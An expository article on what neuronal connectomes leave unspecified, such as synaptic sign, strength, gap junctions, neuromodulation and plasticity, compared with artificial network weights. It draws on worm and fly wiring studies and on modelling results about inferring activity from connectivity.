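# What Neuronal Wiring Diagrams Leave Out and Artificial Network Weights Specify

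## What a connectome is, what network weights are, and how to compare them

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The weights of an artificial neural network are the numbers set during training. A program combines them with an input, such as a sentence or an image, to produce an output. Both connectomes and weights consist largely of big matrices that relate a network's units to one another, which raises the question of whether someone with an AI system's weights is in the same position as a neuroscientist with a connectome.

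The comparison matters to the debate on AI risk. Some participants argue that AI systems are easier to make safe than brains would be because people can access the weights. Others reply that biologists have had a worm's wiring diagram for decades and still cannot explain how the worm works.

### Neurons and the signals between them

A neuron is a cell that maintains a voltage across its outer membrane and passes changes in that voltage on to other cells. Many neurons send nothing until the voltage crosses a threshold, then fire a brief all-or-none pulse called a spike. Others send graded signals, which get stronger as the voltage rises.

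Most signals between neurons cross chemical synapses. There, the sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter, which binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and pushes its voltage up (excitation) or down (inhibition). These signals cross in one direction only. Two neurons often share many synapses, so connectomes give the number of synapses between connected neurons.

A gap junction, or electrical synapse, is a channel that lets current pass directly between two cells. Current runs from the higher voltage to the lower, so the same junction can raise a neuron's voltage at one moment and lower it at the next.

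Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and many small peptides act more slowly and over longer distances. They diffuse past the synapse and change how other neurons and synapses behave for seconds, minutes or longer. Each neuron also has its own threshold, time constant (how quickly its voltage follows an input) and set of ion channels, so two neurons with identical inputs can respond quite differently.

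### The connectome as a matrix

The usual way to write a connectome down is as a matrix $N$ whose entry $N_{ij}$ counts the synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Row $i$ then lists everything that feeds into neuron $i$, and column $j$ everything that neuron $j$ feeds. (Many papers, including both of the worm papers below, order the indices the other way round.)

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify each of them in every individual. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), Varshney, Chen and colleagues assembled the wiring of 279 of them, leaving out the 20 neurons of the feeding organ and three that make no synapses with other neurons. They counted 890 gap junctions and 6,393 chemical synapses. The chemical synapses form 2,194 directed connections, with an average of about three synapses each. They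 estimated that the map, which combined images from three worms, was only about 90 per cent complete.

Even here, the choice of what to count matters. *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2015) adds chemical synapses and gap junctions in one 279 × 279 matrix. Of its 2,990 nonzero entries, 1,962 count only chemical synapses, 796 only gap junctions and 232 both. An entry of 5 could mean five chemical synapses, five gap junctions or a mixture, although the two types affect a neuron's voltage differently.

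The fruit fly's wiring diagram is much larger. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses between them. They reserve the word "connectome" for a wiring diagram of an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain. Their full matrix would have about 19 billion entries, nearly all zero. To exclude false detections, the team treats two neurons as connected only when it finds at least five synapses from one to the other. This gives 2.7 million connections, or roughly one entry in 7,200. The largest connection has more than 2,400 synapses. The synapse and connection counts are all too low. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the images, but the team could attach the receiving side to a traced neuron in only 44.7 per cent of cases.

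### From counts to voltages

A count is not yet an effect. To get from $N$ to activity, a modeller has to write down what a synapse does to the cell that receives it, and a fairly minimal attempt looks like this:

$$\tau_i(m)\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - E_i) + \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}(m)\,N_{ij}\,f\big(V_j - \theta_j(m)\big) + \sum_j g_{ij}(m)\,(V_j - V_i) + I_i(t)$$

$V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and $I_i$ is its input from outside the network, such as light falling on a photoreceptor. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value $E_i$. The first sum adds up the inputs through chemical synapses. The function $f$ converts the sending neuron's voltage into transmitter release, which is zero below the threshold $\theta_j$ and rises above it. The second sum adds up the inputs through gap junctions, with $g_{ij}$ measured relative to the conductance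 of the receiving neuron's membrane. The neuromodulator state $m$ has no term of its own because neuromodulators act by changing the other quantities.

The chemical part follows the model in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), with the threshold written out separately. The gap-junction part is the one Varshney and colleagues used for the worm.

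| Symbol | Meaning | Does a connectome supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| $N_{ij}$ | number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ | Yes, with detection errors |
| $\sigma_{ij}$ | sign: +1 excites, −1 inhibits | No; researchers infer it from other evidence |
| $\alpha_{ij}$ | strength per synapse | No |
| $\tau_i$ | time constant | No |
| $\theta_j$, $E_i$ | threshold and resting voltage | No |
| $f$ | how release grows with voltage | No |
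| $g_{ij}$ | gap-junction conductance | Worm: number of junctions only. Fly: nothing |
| $m$ | neuromodulator state | No |

A hypothetical pair of neurons shows how much the missing rows can matter. Suppose the sender makes 10 synapses onto the receiver, so the connectome entry is 10 in all of the following cases. Suppose also that the sender is active enough that $f = 1$, and that the receiver becomes active at 8 millivolts above rest. If each synapse excites the receiver with a strength of 0.5 millivolts, the receiver settles at 5 millivolts above rest and stays silent. At 1.5 millivolts per synapse, it would settle at 15 and become active. If the synapses are inhibitory, it moves away from its threshold. The receiver's time constant also matters. With the stronger excitatory synapses and a signal that lasts 10 milliseconds, a receiver with a time constant of 10 milliseconds rises 9.5 millivolts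 and crosses the threshold, but one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds rises only 1.4 millivolts and stays silent.

The same thing happens with real wiring. Varshney and colleagues calculated how long an uneven distribution of charge would take to fade across the worm's gap-junction network. They had to assume the electrical values, including a conductance of 200 picosiemens for every gap junction. The slowest-fading pattern lasts about 83 milliseconds if no current leaks through the neurons' membranes, but about 16 milliseconds with a plausible leak of 100 picosiemens per neuron. The map does not contain the leak value, which changes the prediction fivefold. In the journal version of the paper, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) combined the two kinds of synapse. They did not know the ratio between the conductance of a single gap junction and that of a single chemical synapse, so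 they also had to assume the two were equal.

The fly model illustrates how many values a modeller has to find outside the connectome. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types and assumed that all cells of a type share the same properties, so that the network repeats itself across the visual field. The connectome then supplied 2,355 distinct synapse counts. Another 604 values, the signs of the connections, came from data on neurotransmitters and receptors, though some were guesses. That left 734 values open: 604 synaptic strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages (one cell type counts twice because its two parts behave separately). The team set these by training the model to detect motion. Without the assumption of shared properties, there would be far more values to find, and the model already omits gap junctions and neuromodulators.

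The table omits another gap, change over time, because the equation treats $N$ and $\alpha$ as fixed. Synapses change with experience, but a connectome captures them at a single moment. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, raised this objection to connectome-based models in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, calling such change "what makes a brain a brain".

### A layer of an artificial network

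The basic building block of an artificial network is the layer, and its formula is short:

$$\text{output} = f(Wx + b)$$

Here $x is the list of inputs, which come either from the outside world or from the previous layer. $W$ is the weight matrix, and its entry $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$ in the sum for output $i$. The list $b$ holds the biases, one constant added to each sum. Used loosely, "weights" includes the biases too. The function $f$ is a fixed rule applied to each sum, and very often it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

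For inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 2, the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5. With a bias of 1, the sum would be −0.5 and the output 0. The calculation requires no estimates. A weights file contains $W$ and $b$ for every layer. The architecture and inference code specify $f$ and the order of the layers, and the user supplies $x$.

The neuron equation reduces to something close to this formula. Remove the gap junctions, hold the neuromodulators constant and wait until the voltages stop changing, and what remains is

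$$V_i = E_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,f(V_j - \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad w_{ij} = \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}$$

The neuron model clearly resembles an artificial layer, except that its nonlinearity comes before the sum instead of after it and its neurons may feed back on one another. The counterpart of an artificial weight is $w_{ij}$, the product of sign, strength and count, and a connectome supplies only one of these factors. The bias corresponds roughly to the resting voltage and threshold. The time constant, gap junctions and neuromodulators have no counterpart in the layer.

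Network scientists also call the entries of a connectome matrix "weights", but these differ from the weights of an artificial network. *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* describes the worm's wiring as a "directed, weighted network", where the weights are synapse counts and so can't be negative. An artificial weight can be positive or negative, and it is the exact multiplier that the computation uses.

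### Specification and explanation

A system's input-output behaviour is the rule that maps every possible input to an output, including inputs nobody has tried. One record of a system is a more complete specification than another if fewer input-output behaviours are compatible with the first. A record is a complete specification if exactly one behaviour is compatible with it. If several are, the record underdetermines the behaviour, as the count of 10 did for the invented pair of neurons.

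A matrix of synapse counts or network weights is compatible with almost any behaviour until someone adds a rule for using it. A fair comparison therefore pairs the connectome with the best available equation for neurons, and the weights file with its code.

An unknown value matters only if changing it changes the behaviour of interest, so the number of missing values is a poor measure of a record. Suppose the synapses in the invented pair are excitatory and all that matters is whether a sustained signal eventually activates the receiver. Every strength above 0.8 millivolts per synapse then gives the same answer. A connectome might therefore determine coarse features of behaviour without determining the exact voltages. We can't tell from the table how often this happens; that would take mathematics and experiment.

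An explanation is a short account that a person can use to predict and alter a system's behaviour. For example, the fly's T4 neurons respond to bright edges moving in one direction. In the model of Lappalainen and colleagues, as in recordings from living flies, a T4 cell receives fast excitation from one part of its visual field and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring part. An edge moving in the preferred direction excites the cell before the inhibition builds up, whereas an edge moving the opposite way triggers the inhibition early enough to cancel the excitation. This explanation takes only a few lines, while the model has about 1.5 million connections. A person could also use it to alter the cell's behaviour, since removing the delay should make the cell lose much of its preference for one direction.

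People can also form a candidate explanation from a record that is far from complete. Besides their compound eyes, flies have three small eyes, called ocelli, on top of the head. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the pathways from the ocelli and found neurons that appear to receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the one on the opposite side. From this they hypothesise that the fly rolls its head and body to turn the ocelli towards light, which may be wrong but can be tested by experiment. To form this hypothesis, they needed the wiring and a prediction of each neuron's transmitter, but no strengths, thresholds or time constants.

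Arguments about connectomes often fail to separate specifying the brain's activity from understanding it. In 2012 the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated the value of connectomes at Columbia University. According to The Transmitter, Seung argued that a connectome could reveal the brain's computations, and Movshon answered that someone who knew every connection still would not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. Movshon's reply can mean that wiring does not determine the activity of the neurons, in which case measuring the signs, strengths and time constants would go a long way towards answering him. It can also mean that a person could know all those numbers and still not understand the brain, an objection that further measurement alone would not answer.

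## What electron microscopy shows of synaptic sign, strength and electrical coupling

Electron microscopy images contain evidence about some of the values missing from the connectomes built from them. The images show how large a synapse is, and synapses that release different transmitters look slightly different. Researchers have combined this evidence with genetic data and recordings from the same kinds of neuron to estimate the sign and strength of chemical synapses. They have made much less progress with gap junctions, because the resolution of the fly images is too low to show them.

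### From tissue to a count matrix

To prepare a brain for electron microscopy, researchers lock its proteins in place with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and harden it in resin. The metals bind to membranes and scatter electrons, so the outlines of cells look dark in the images. For the whole fly brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped, a team cut the block into thin slices and sent a beam of electrons through each one. For the HemiBrain, a separate dataset that covers about a third of another fly's central brain, a beam of ions shaved the block and a microscope imaged each fresh surface. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) used both datasets in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*. They give the resolution within each image as 4 nanometres for the whole brain and 8 for the HemiBrain.

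Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron's membrane from one to the next. It sometimes breaks a neuron into pieces, so the synapses on the detached branches are no longer linked to the rest of the cell. It also sometimes fuses two neurons and assigns one cell's synapses to the other. Proofreaders correct these mistakes by hand, and for the whole fly brain they made more than 1.36 million edits.

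Other software searches for synapses. On the sending side of a fly synapse, vesicles (small packets of transmitter) gather around a dense structure called a T-bar. The T-bar sits next to the cleft, the narrow gap between the sending and receiving cells. One sending site usually faces several receiving neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues count each pairing of a sending site with a receiving site as one synapse, so a single T-bar can add to several entries in the matrix. The entry $N_{ij}$ is the number of pairings from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$.

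When Eckstein and colleagues checked 4,306 of the detector's sending sites by eye, 32 per cent were false. They use a cut-off on the detector's score that removes about 60 per cent of the false sites, but also about 13 per cent of the real ones. About 18 per cent of the sites left in the sample would then still be false. This figure doesn't apply to the whole brain, because the sample drew evenly from all parts of the neuron, including the cell body, where false detections are more common. The team also discards sites on and near the cell body.

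Even after filtering, the median fly neuron has 202 synapses in the whole-brain dataset and 386 in the HemiBrain. The two datasets contain partly different neurons, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a nearly twofold difference within one species suggests that an entry in the matrix depends on the staining, the microscope and the software as well as the animal.

### Predicting sign from the transmitter

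In mammals, experts can often tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by the shape of the vesicles or the symmetry of the synapse. In insects, nobody can do this reliably by eye. Laboratories can identify a neuron's transmitter by labelling the genes or proteins involved in making it, but this can take weeks for each cell type. When Eckstein and colleagues wrote their paper, biologists knew the transmitter of only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain.

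They trained an artificial neural network on neurons with known transmitters. They found 3,025 such neurons in the whole-brain images, with about 212,000 synapses between them, and cut out a cube of image 640 nanometres wide around each synapse. The network used only this cube to classify the synapse as releasing one of six transmitters: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine or octopamine. They tested it on 185 neurons left out of the training. It classified 87 per cent of individual synapses correctly, averaged across the six transmitters. When each neuron was assigned the transmitter predicted most often across its synapses, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. The corresponding HemiBrain figures were 78 and 91 per cent.

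Voting helps when errors are scattered, because the correctly classified synapses outnumber the others, but not when the network misclassifies a whole cell type. Kenyon cells, which are central to the fly's memory for smells, release acetylcholine, but the network assigned them dopamine in both brains. The team had left them out of the training data because their synapses look unusual. The network did worst on serotonin, identifying only 33 per cent of the known serotonin cell types in the whole brain, probably because the training data contained just five serotonin neurons. The predictions for the two brains agree on 95 per cent of 2,626 matched cell types. This is reassuring about image quality but is not a measure of accuracy, since the Kenyon cells were wrong in both brains.

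Eckstein and colleagues also tried to find out which features the network was using. They generated altered images in which a synapse changed from one transmitter class to another, then looked for the differences. Acetylcholine synapses had a brighter cleft than GABA or glutamate synapses, and glutamate vesicles were slightly larger than GABA vesicles. But a simple classifier that used three such features was only 52 per cent accurate on the three most common transmitters, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The network evidently uses other differences that nobody has yet described.

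The vote also assumes that each neuron releases only one of the six transmitters. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* casts some doubt on this. Among 7,102 neurons from fly larvae, 612 had active genes for handling both GABA and glutamate, and 361 for both GABA and acetylcholine. An active gene doesn't prove that the neuron releases the transmitter, and the figures for adult flies may be lower. But a neuron that did release two transmitters could excite and inhibit the same partner.

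### Why the transmitter does not settle the sign

Even if every transmitter prediction were correct, the sign of a connection would still depend on the receiving neuron's receptors. The transmitter depends only on the sending neuron $j$, so modellers who use it to infer the sign $\sigma_{ij}$ in the neuron equation give every entry in column $j$ the same sign. Receptors can make the sign vary within that column.

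In the worm, the neuron AIY releases acetylcholine, which excites the neuron RIB and inhibits the neuron AIZ. In the fly, acetylcholine generally excites and GABA generally inhibits, but glutamate can do either. Eckstein and colleagues calculated from gene-activity data that about 80 per cent of neurons in the fly's central brain have active genes for both the main inhibitory glutamate receptor and at least one excitatory one. Most reported effects of glutamate in the central brain are inhibitory, so inhibition is a reasonable first guess, but it could be wrong for any particular connection.

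In one of their examples, the same wiring and transmitter could turn a fly in either direction, depending on whether glutamate excites or inhibits the neurons that receive it. Activating a neuron called MBON26 makes the fly turn. MBON26 connects to DNa03, a neuron that controls turning, both directly and through a neuron that probably releases glutamate. Activating MBON26 on one side should turn the fly towards that side if glutamate only inhibits, and the other way if it only excites. Eckstein and colleagues suspect that glutamate excites DNa03 and inhibits MBON26, which would give a stronger turn to the opposite side.

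In *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data*, Fenyves, Szilágyi and colleagues (2020) used gene activity, not images, to predict the signs of the worm's synapses. For each connection, they looked up the sending neuron's transmitter and checked which matching receptor genes were active in the receiving neuron. They labelled the synapses excitatory if all the matching receptors were excitatory, inhibitory if all were inhibitory, and complex if the receiving neuron had both kinds. They made no prediction if the transmitter was unknown or they found no matching receptor.

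| Prediction | Synapses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory | 9,070 | 44% |
| Inhibitory | 2,580 | 13% |
| Complex | 3,413 | 17% |
| None | 5,526 | 27% |

Even in the worm, where biologists know the neurons individually and have gene-activity data for them, the method gives a definite sign to only 57 per cent of synapses. The complex cases arise because gene-activity data show which receptors a neuron can make, but not where on the cell it puts them. A neuron may well have excitatory receptors facing one partner and inhibitory receptors facing another.

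Few experiments measure the sign directly. Fenyves and colleagues found such evidence for 12 connections between neurons. Their method predicted the opposite sign for one of them, while predictions from the transmitter alone did so for six. Twelve of 3,638 connections is a small sample, but the difference supports including receptors. Their results agreed with an earlier computational model of the worm's locomotion circuit on 70 per cent of synapses but only 53 per cent of connections, which is modest given how few values a sign can take.

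Harris, Wytock and Kovács (2022), in *Computational Inference of Synaptic Polarities in Neuronal Networks*, later used rules about which transmitters and receptors go together to resolve 356 signs beyond the 1,752 they took as known, but the list is still incomplete. The direction of the current through a receptor also depends on the concentrations of ions inside and outside the cell and on the cell's voltage at the time. The gene data contain neither, and all these methods assume that a given type of receptor always pushes the voltage the same way.

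### Count, share and size as stand-ins for strength

Strength is harder to test than sign because it can take any value. Modellers usually estimate it with one of three rules. For a connection of strength $|w_{ij}|$, the rules are

$$|w_{ij}| = c\,N_{ij}, \qquad |w_{ij}| = c\,\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}}, \qquad |w_{ij}| = c\sum_{s} a_s$$

The left-hand rule uses the absolute synapse count, the middle rule uses the sender's share of all synapses onto the receiver, and the right-hand rule adds up the areas $a_s$ of the individual synapses from $j$ to $i$. In each rule, the constant $c$ converts anatomy into voltage, and its value has to come from recordings.

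The rules can give very different estimates of connection strength. For example, a neuron might make 10 synapses onto a small cell that receives 50 in total, and 10 onto a large cell that receives 500. The two connections are equally strong by absolute count, but by share of input the connection to the large cell is a tenth as strong. If the synapses onto the large cell have twice the area, that connection is twice as strong by size.

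A physical argument for using the share is that a large cell has more membrane for current to leak through, so the same current changes its voltage less. If the number of synapses a cell receives grows with its surface area, dividing by that number roughly corrects for the difference.

The best evidence that a synapse's size indicates its strength comes from the mouse. For *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of the cortical area that processes touch, then found the synapses between the same two cells under the electron microscope. They report a linear relationship between synapse size and strength. *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), a doctoral thesis by one member of the team, describes the experiment in detail. He and a colleague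 made one neuron spike many times, measured the average response in the other and filled both with a dye so they could find them again. They measured the size of each synapse by its postsynaptic density, a dark patch of protein on the receiving side.

The thesis gives results for ten pairs, joined by 16 synapses. Four pairs had one synapse and six had two. The average responses ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 millivolts, a fifteenfold spread, and correlated with the total area of the postsynaptic densities ($r = 0.73$). In a count matrix, all ten connections would have an entry of 1 or 2. The count therefore contains very little information about strength for these neurons, and a modeller would need the areas.

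Ten pairs is a small sample, and their responses were larger on average than those of the 38 other pairs Schuhknecht analysed. He recorded from 59 connected pairs, but most failed the quality checks, often because the dye hadn't filled one of the cells properly. The slope of the line relating area to response is also uncertain by about 30 per cent. The line predicts only the average response, while the amount of transmitter a synapse releases varies from one spike to the next. Holler and colleagues estimate that each synapse contains at least 2.7 release sites on average, and Schuhknecht puts the chance that a site releases transmitter after a given spike at about 60 per cent.

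Synapse count is probably a better guide to connection strength in flies than in mice. A fly neuron can make anywhere from one synapse to hundreds onto a partner, so the count varies far more than in the mouse pairs, and the synapses differ less in size. Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022), in *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, found that in fly larvae the number of synapses in a connection accurately predicts their total area, for several transmitters. If area tracks strength in flies as it does in mice, count should predict strength almost as well as area does. But Barnes and colleagues measured only anatomy, so the link between area and strength in flies is inferred from mice, a very different animal.

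Recordings from the fly's smell system give a more direct test. The connections from smell receptors to the neurons they feed have about 23 synapses each, according to *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit*, and a single spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by about 5 millivolts. That is roughly 0.2 millivolts per synapse if their effects add up. A modeller could use this as a value for $c$, but only for this kind of connection.

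Liu, Davoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic features underlying diverse synaptic connection strengths and subcellular computation*, studied the next stage of the same pathway. Earlier experimenters had activated single sending neurons with light and recorded the responses of neurons in a region called the lateral horn. Liu and colleagues matched those recordings to the same cell types in the HemiBrain. The responses grew roughly in line with the number of synapses divided by the receiving neuron's surface area, as the leaky-membrane argument predicts. This favours correcting the synapse count for the receiving neuron's size over using the raw count.

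The connections that didn't fit tended to involve senders that made most of their synapses onto the receiver's axon, the branch that carries its output, instead of its dendrites, the branches that usually collect input. A model that treated the axon and the dendrites as separate compartments fitted the data better. This could matter across the brain, since Eckstein and colleagues found that about a fifth of the fly's synapses run from one axon to another. The images show where on the cell a synapse sits, but a matrix with one number per pair of neurons discards that information.

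A synapse's distance from the rest of the cell seems to matter less than one might expect, given that voltage fades as it travels along a branch. Liu and colleagues found no systematic effect of distance on the recorded responses. Moreno-Sanchez, Vasserman and colleagues (2024), in *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers*, modelled fly neurons that respond to approaching objects and found that the shape of their dendrites evens out the effects of individual synapses. Both results make the synapse count a better guide to connection strength than it would otherwise be.

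The share of input also worked better than the raw count in a model of a fully mapped motor circuit in fly larvae, described in the conference abstract *Relating synaptic connectivity to function based on a full contactome* (Waitzmann, 2025). The version based on shares assigned the correct roles to individual neurons. But the researchers also adjusted the scaling of the shares to fit the circuit's function, so some of the improvement may come from the fitting.

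Nobody has shown that a single rule works for all connections. The mouse pairs were all excitatory, and the lateral horn pathway uses acetylcholine, so neither gives a value of $c$ for inhibitory synapses. A model with the wrong balance of excitation and inhibition could be very inaccurate even if every count in it is right.

### Gap junctions

At a gap junction, the membranes of two neurons come within a few nanometres of each other, and channels run through both. Researchers can recognise many gap junctions in images of the worm, but the counts are not settled. An earlier map by Varshney and colleagues has 890 gap junctions among 279 neurons, while the map Fenyves and colleagues used lists 2,167 electrical connections among 300 neurons. The maps cover different sets of neurons and may count connections differently, so the difference doesn't directly measure how many the earlier map missed.

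The fly maps contain no electrical synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues say that identifying them will require a dataset with higher resolution. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits, told The Transmitter that two cells may have both chemical and electrical links, and that someone who sees only the chemical ones will miss many parallel routes through the circuit. Suppose neuron A excites B, B excites C, and an electrical synapse also joins A to C. The fly map would show only the route through B. A researcher who used it to predict the effect of silencing B would wrongly expect A's signals to stop reaching C.

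Finding a gap junction doesn't give its conductance, which depends on how many channels it contains, which proteins they are made of and how many are open. The cell can change the number of open channels without altering the junction's appearance. An ordinary image also doesn't show whether current passes equally well both ways, as the neuron equation assumes. With the 200 picosiemens that Varshney and colleagues assumed for every junction, a voltage difference of 10 millivolts drives 2 picoamperes, whichever cell has the higher voltage. Some real junctions rectify, passing current more easily in one direction. A modeller would need at least two conductances for each of these, but the worm map gives only a count.

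### Adding molecular labels

Most of these gaps exist because the heavy-metal stain shows membranes and dense clumps of protein but doesn't distinguish one receptor or channel protein from another. Gene-activity data distinguish these proteins but don't show where they are on the cell. Researchers therefore need to locate particular proteins at particular synapses.

Scientists at Janelia, where much of the fly mapping took place, are making markers that could help identify electrical synapses in the connectome, according to The Transmitter's 2025 article. Marder expects that adding these synapses will reveal a lot that is still unknown. Expansion microscopy is another way to show molecules together with fine anatomy. Researchers label chosen proteins with fluorescent markers and embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, pulling the tissue's structures apart so that a light microscope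 can resolve much finer detail.

Eckstein and colleagues suggest that labelling every synapse may be unnecessary. Neurons from a few hundred cell types with known transmitters were enough to train their network to predict the transmitters of the rest. If researchers could use very high-resolution light or electron microscopy to locate the receptors between some hundreds of connected pairs of neurons, a network might learn to predict receptors across the brain in the same way. This would work only if receptors, like transmitters, leave a visible trace in ordinary images, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

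Neuromodulators are harder to identify. Electron microscopy shows dark cores in some of the vesicles that carry them, but a dark core alone does not show which of the fly's roughly 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones is inside. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* notes that robust methods for detecting this kind of signalling do not yet exist. Even a label for the peptide would show only which neurons can send the signal, not how much of it is present while the animal behaves.

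### One animal at one moment

Even a fully labelled map would show a single brain at the time of death. Preparing and slicing the tissue destroys it, so researchers can't map a brain, let the animal learn something and map the same brain again. They have to compare different animals, in which the effects of learning are mixed up with ordinary differences between individuals. The Transmitter describes the circuits of different flies as strikingly similar but not exactly the same.

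Synapse size, the best anatomical guide to synaptic strength in the mouse, changes with experience. Trimming some of a rodent's whiskers strengthens certain connections in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and the synapses in those connections are larger. An estimate of strength based on size therefore applies to the moment when the tissue was fixed, and may not hold after further learning.

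A synapse's sign can also change. Fenyves and colleagues point out that gene activity in the worm shifts during development, learning and ageing, and that neurons can switch transmitters or replace excitatory receptors with inhibitory ones. Some of the synapses they labelled complex may excite at one stage of the worm's life and inhibit at another. The gene data and the wiring come from different worms, so combining them also assumes that the animals were in similar states.

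A large synapse may have grown through recent learning or been large since the animal was young, and one image can't show which. The image also can't show how the synapse would respond to further activity. To simulate an animal that learns, a modeller would need a second equation for how synapse counts and strengths change with activity, and would have to get it from experiments on living synapses.

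## Mathematical results on how far a wiring diagram fixes activity

Three neurons are enough to show how much activity can vary on one wiring diagram. Neuron A makes 10 synapses onto C and 5 onto B, and B makes 10 onto C. Suppose that A is active at 1, that each synapse has a strength of 0.1, and that a neuron's output equals its summed input, or zero if the sum is negative. B then receives 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. C receives 10 × 0.1 = 1 directly from A, and B adds to this or subtracts from it. The result depends on properties that the synapse counts don't include:

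| Effect of B on C | Strength of each synapse from B | Output of B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excites | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Inhibits | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inhibits | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either, but B's threshold is above 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Recording C would rule out some of these cases, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal B's activity. Suppose that B inhibits C, that every synapse has a strength of 0.1, and that each neuron also has a gain, a number that multiplies its output. With gains of 1, B and C are both half as active as A. If B has a gain of 1/2 and C a gain of 2/3, B is a quarter as active as A, but C is still half as active as A. These ratios hold whatever A's activity, so someone who recorded only A and C could never tell the two circuits apart.

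They would differ if B were silenced. C would then be as active as A with a gain of 1, but only two thirds as active with a gain of 2/3. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) uses the term "degeneracy" for this many-to-one relation between a neuron's parameters and its output. It warns that neurons that behave equivalently in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance. A model that reproduces a circuit's normal output may therefore still mispredict the effect of an experimental intervention.

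### Two networks with the same connections

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, the neuroscientists Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) study how far this problem extends in larger networks, and how many recordings it takes to solve it. They simulate pairs of recurrent networks, in which signals can travel round loops and return to the neuron they came from. One network in each pair, the teacher, stands in for a brain whose connectome is known. The other, the student, has the teacher's connections but not its neuronal parameters, such as gains and biases.

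A typical network of this kind obeys a simpler version of the neuron equation, with a gain added:

$$\tau\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j + I_i(t), \qquad r_j = \gamma_j\,f(V_j - \theta_j)$$

where $r_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $\gamma_j$ its gain. The threshold $\theta_j$ does the job of a bias. The student starts with different gains and thresholds, and training adjusts them to make its behaviour more like the teacher's.

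The result depends heavily on how we define "more like". One option is to train the student on the task, so that it produces the right output for each input. In the full paper on the theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar report that the connectome often does not fix the dynamics of a network that performs a specific task. The student can give the right output while its neurons behave differently from the teacher's, as B did in the pair of circuits with different gains.

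The other option is to train the student to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons. The error to reduce is then something like

$$E = \sum_{i \in R}\int \big(r_i^{\text{student}}(t) - r_i^{\text{teacher}}(t)\big)^2\,dt$$

where $R$ is the set of recorded neurons. The test is whether the student also matches the teacher's other neurons, which played no part in the training. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recordings from a small subset could remove the ambiguity and bring the student's dynamics into agreement with the teacher's. Without the connectome, training on a subset did not allow them to infer the activity of the rest.

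They also applied the method to teacher networks built from two real fly connectomes, the larval circuit that controls movement and the adult circuit that tracks head direction. Across the networks they studied, recording a small number of neurons was enough to infer the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance. The minimum number needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on its number of neurons.

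### Why the size of the network can drop out

Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns in the neurons' joint activity. If a thousand neurons all rise and fall together, the activity has one dimension, even if some neurons change more than others. If two such groups vary independently, it has two.

A simplified case shows why this number can matter more than the number of neurons. Suppose the connection matrix is a sum of only $D$ patterns:

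$$w_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} m_{ik}\,n_{jk}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} m_{ik}\,z_k(t), \quad z_k(t) = \sum_j n_{jk}\,r_j(t)$$

The unknown gains and thresholds affect the $D$ signals $z_k$, but the numbers $m_{ik}$, which determine how much of each signal reaches neuron $i$, depend only on the connections. Someone who knows the connections and can work out the synaptic input to $D$ suitable neurons can therefore solve for the signals and calculate the input to every other neuron.

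With $D = 2$, three neurons might have $m$ values of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, −1). If the first receives an input of 3 and the second receives 5 at the same moment, then $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 2$, so the third must receive 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. The calculation is the same however many neurons the network has. If the connections were unknown, the third neuron's values of $m$ would be too, and the two measurements would be compatible with any input to it.

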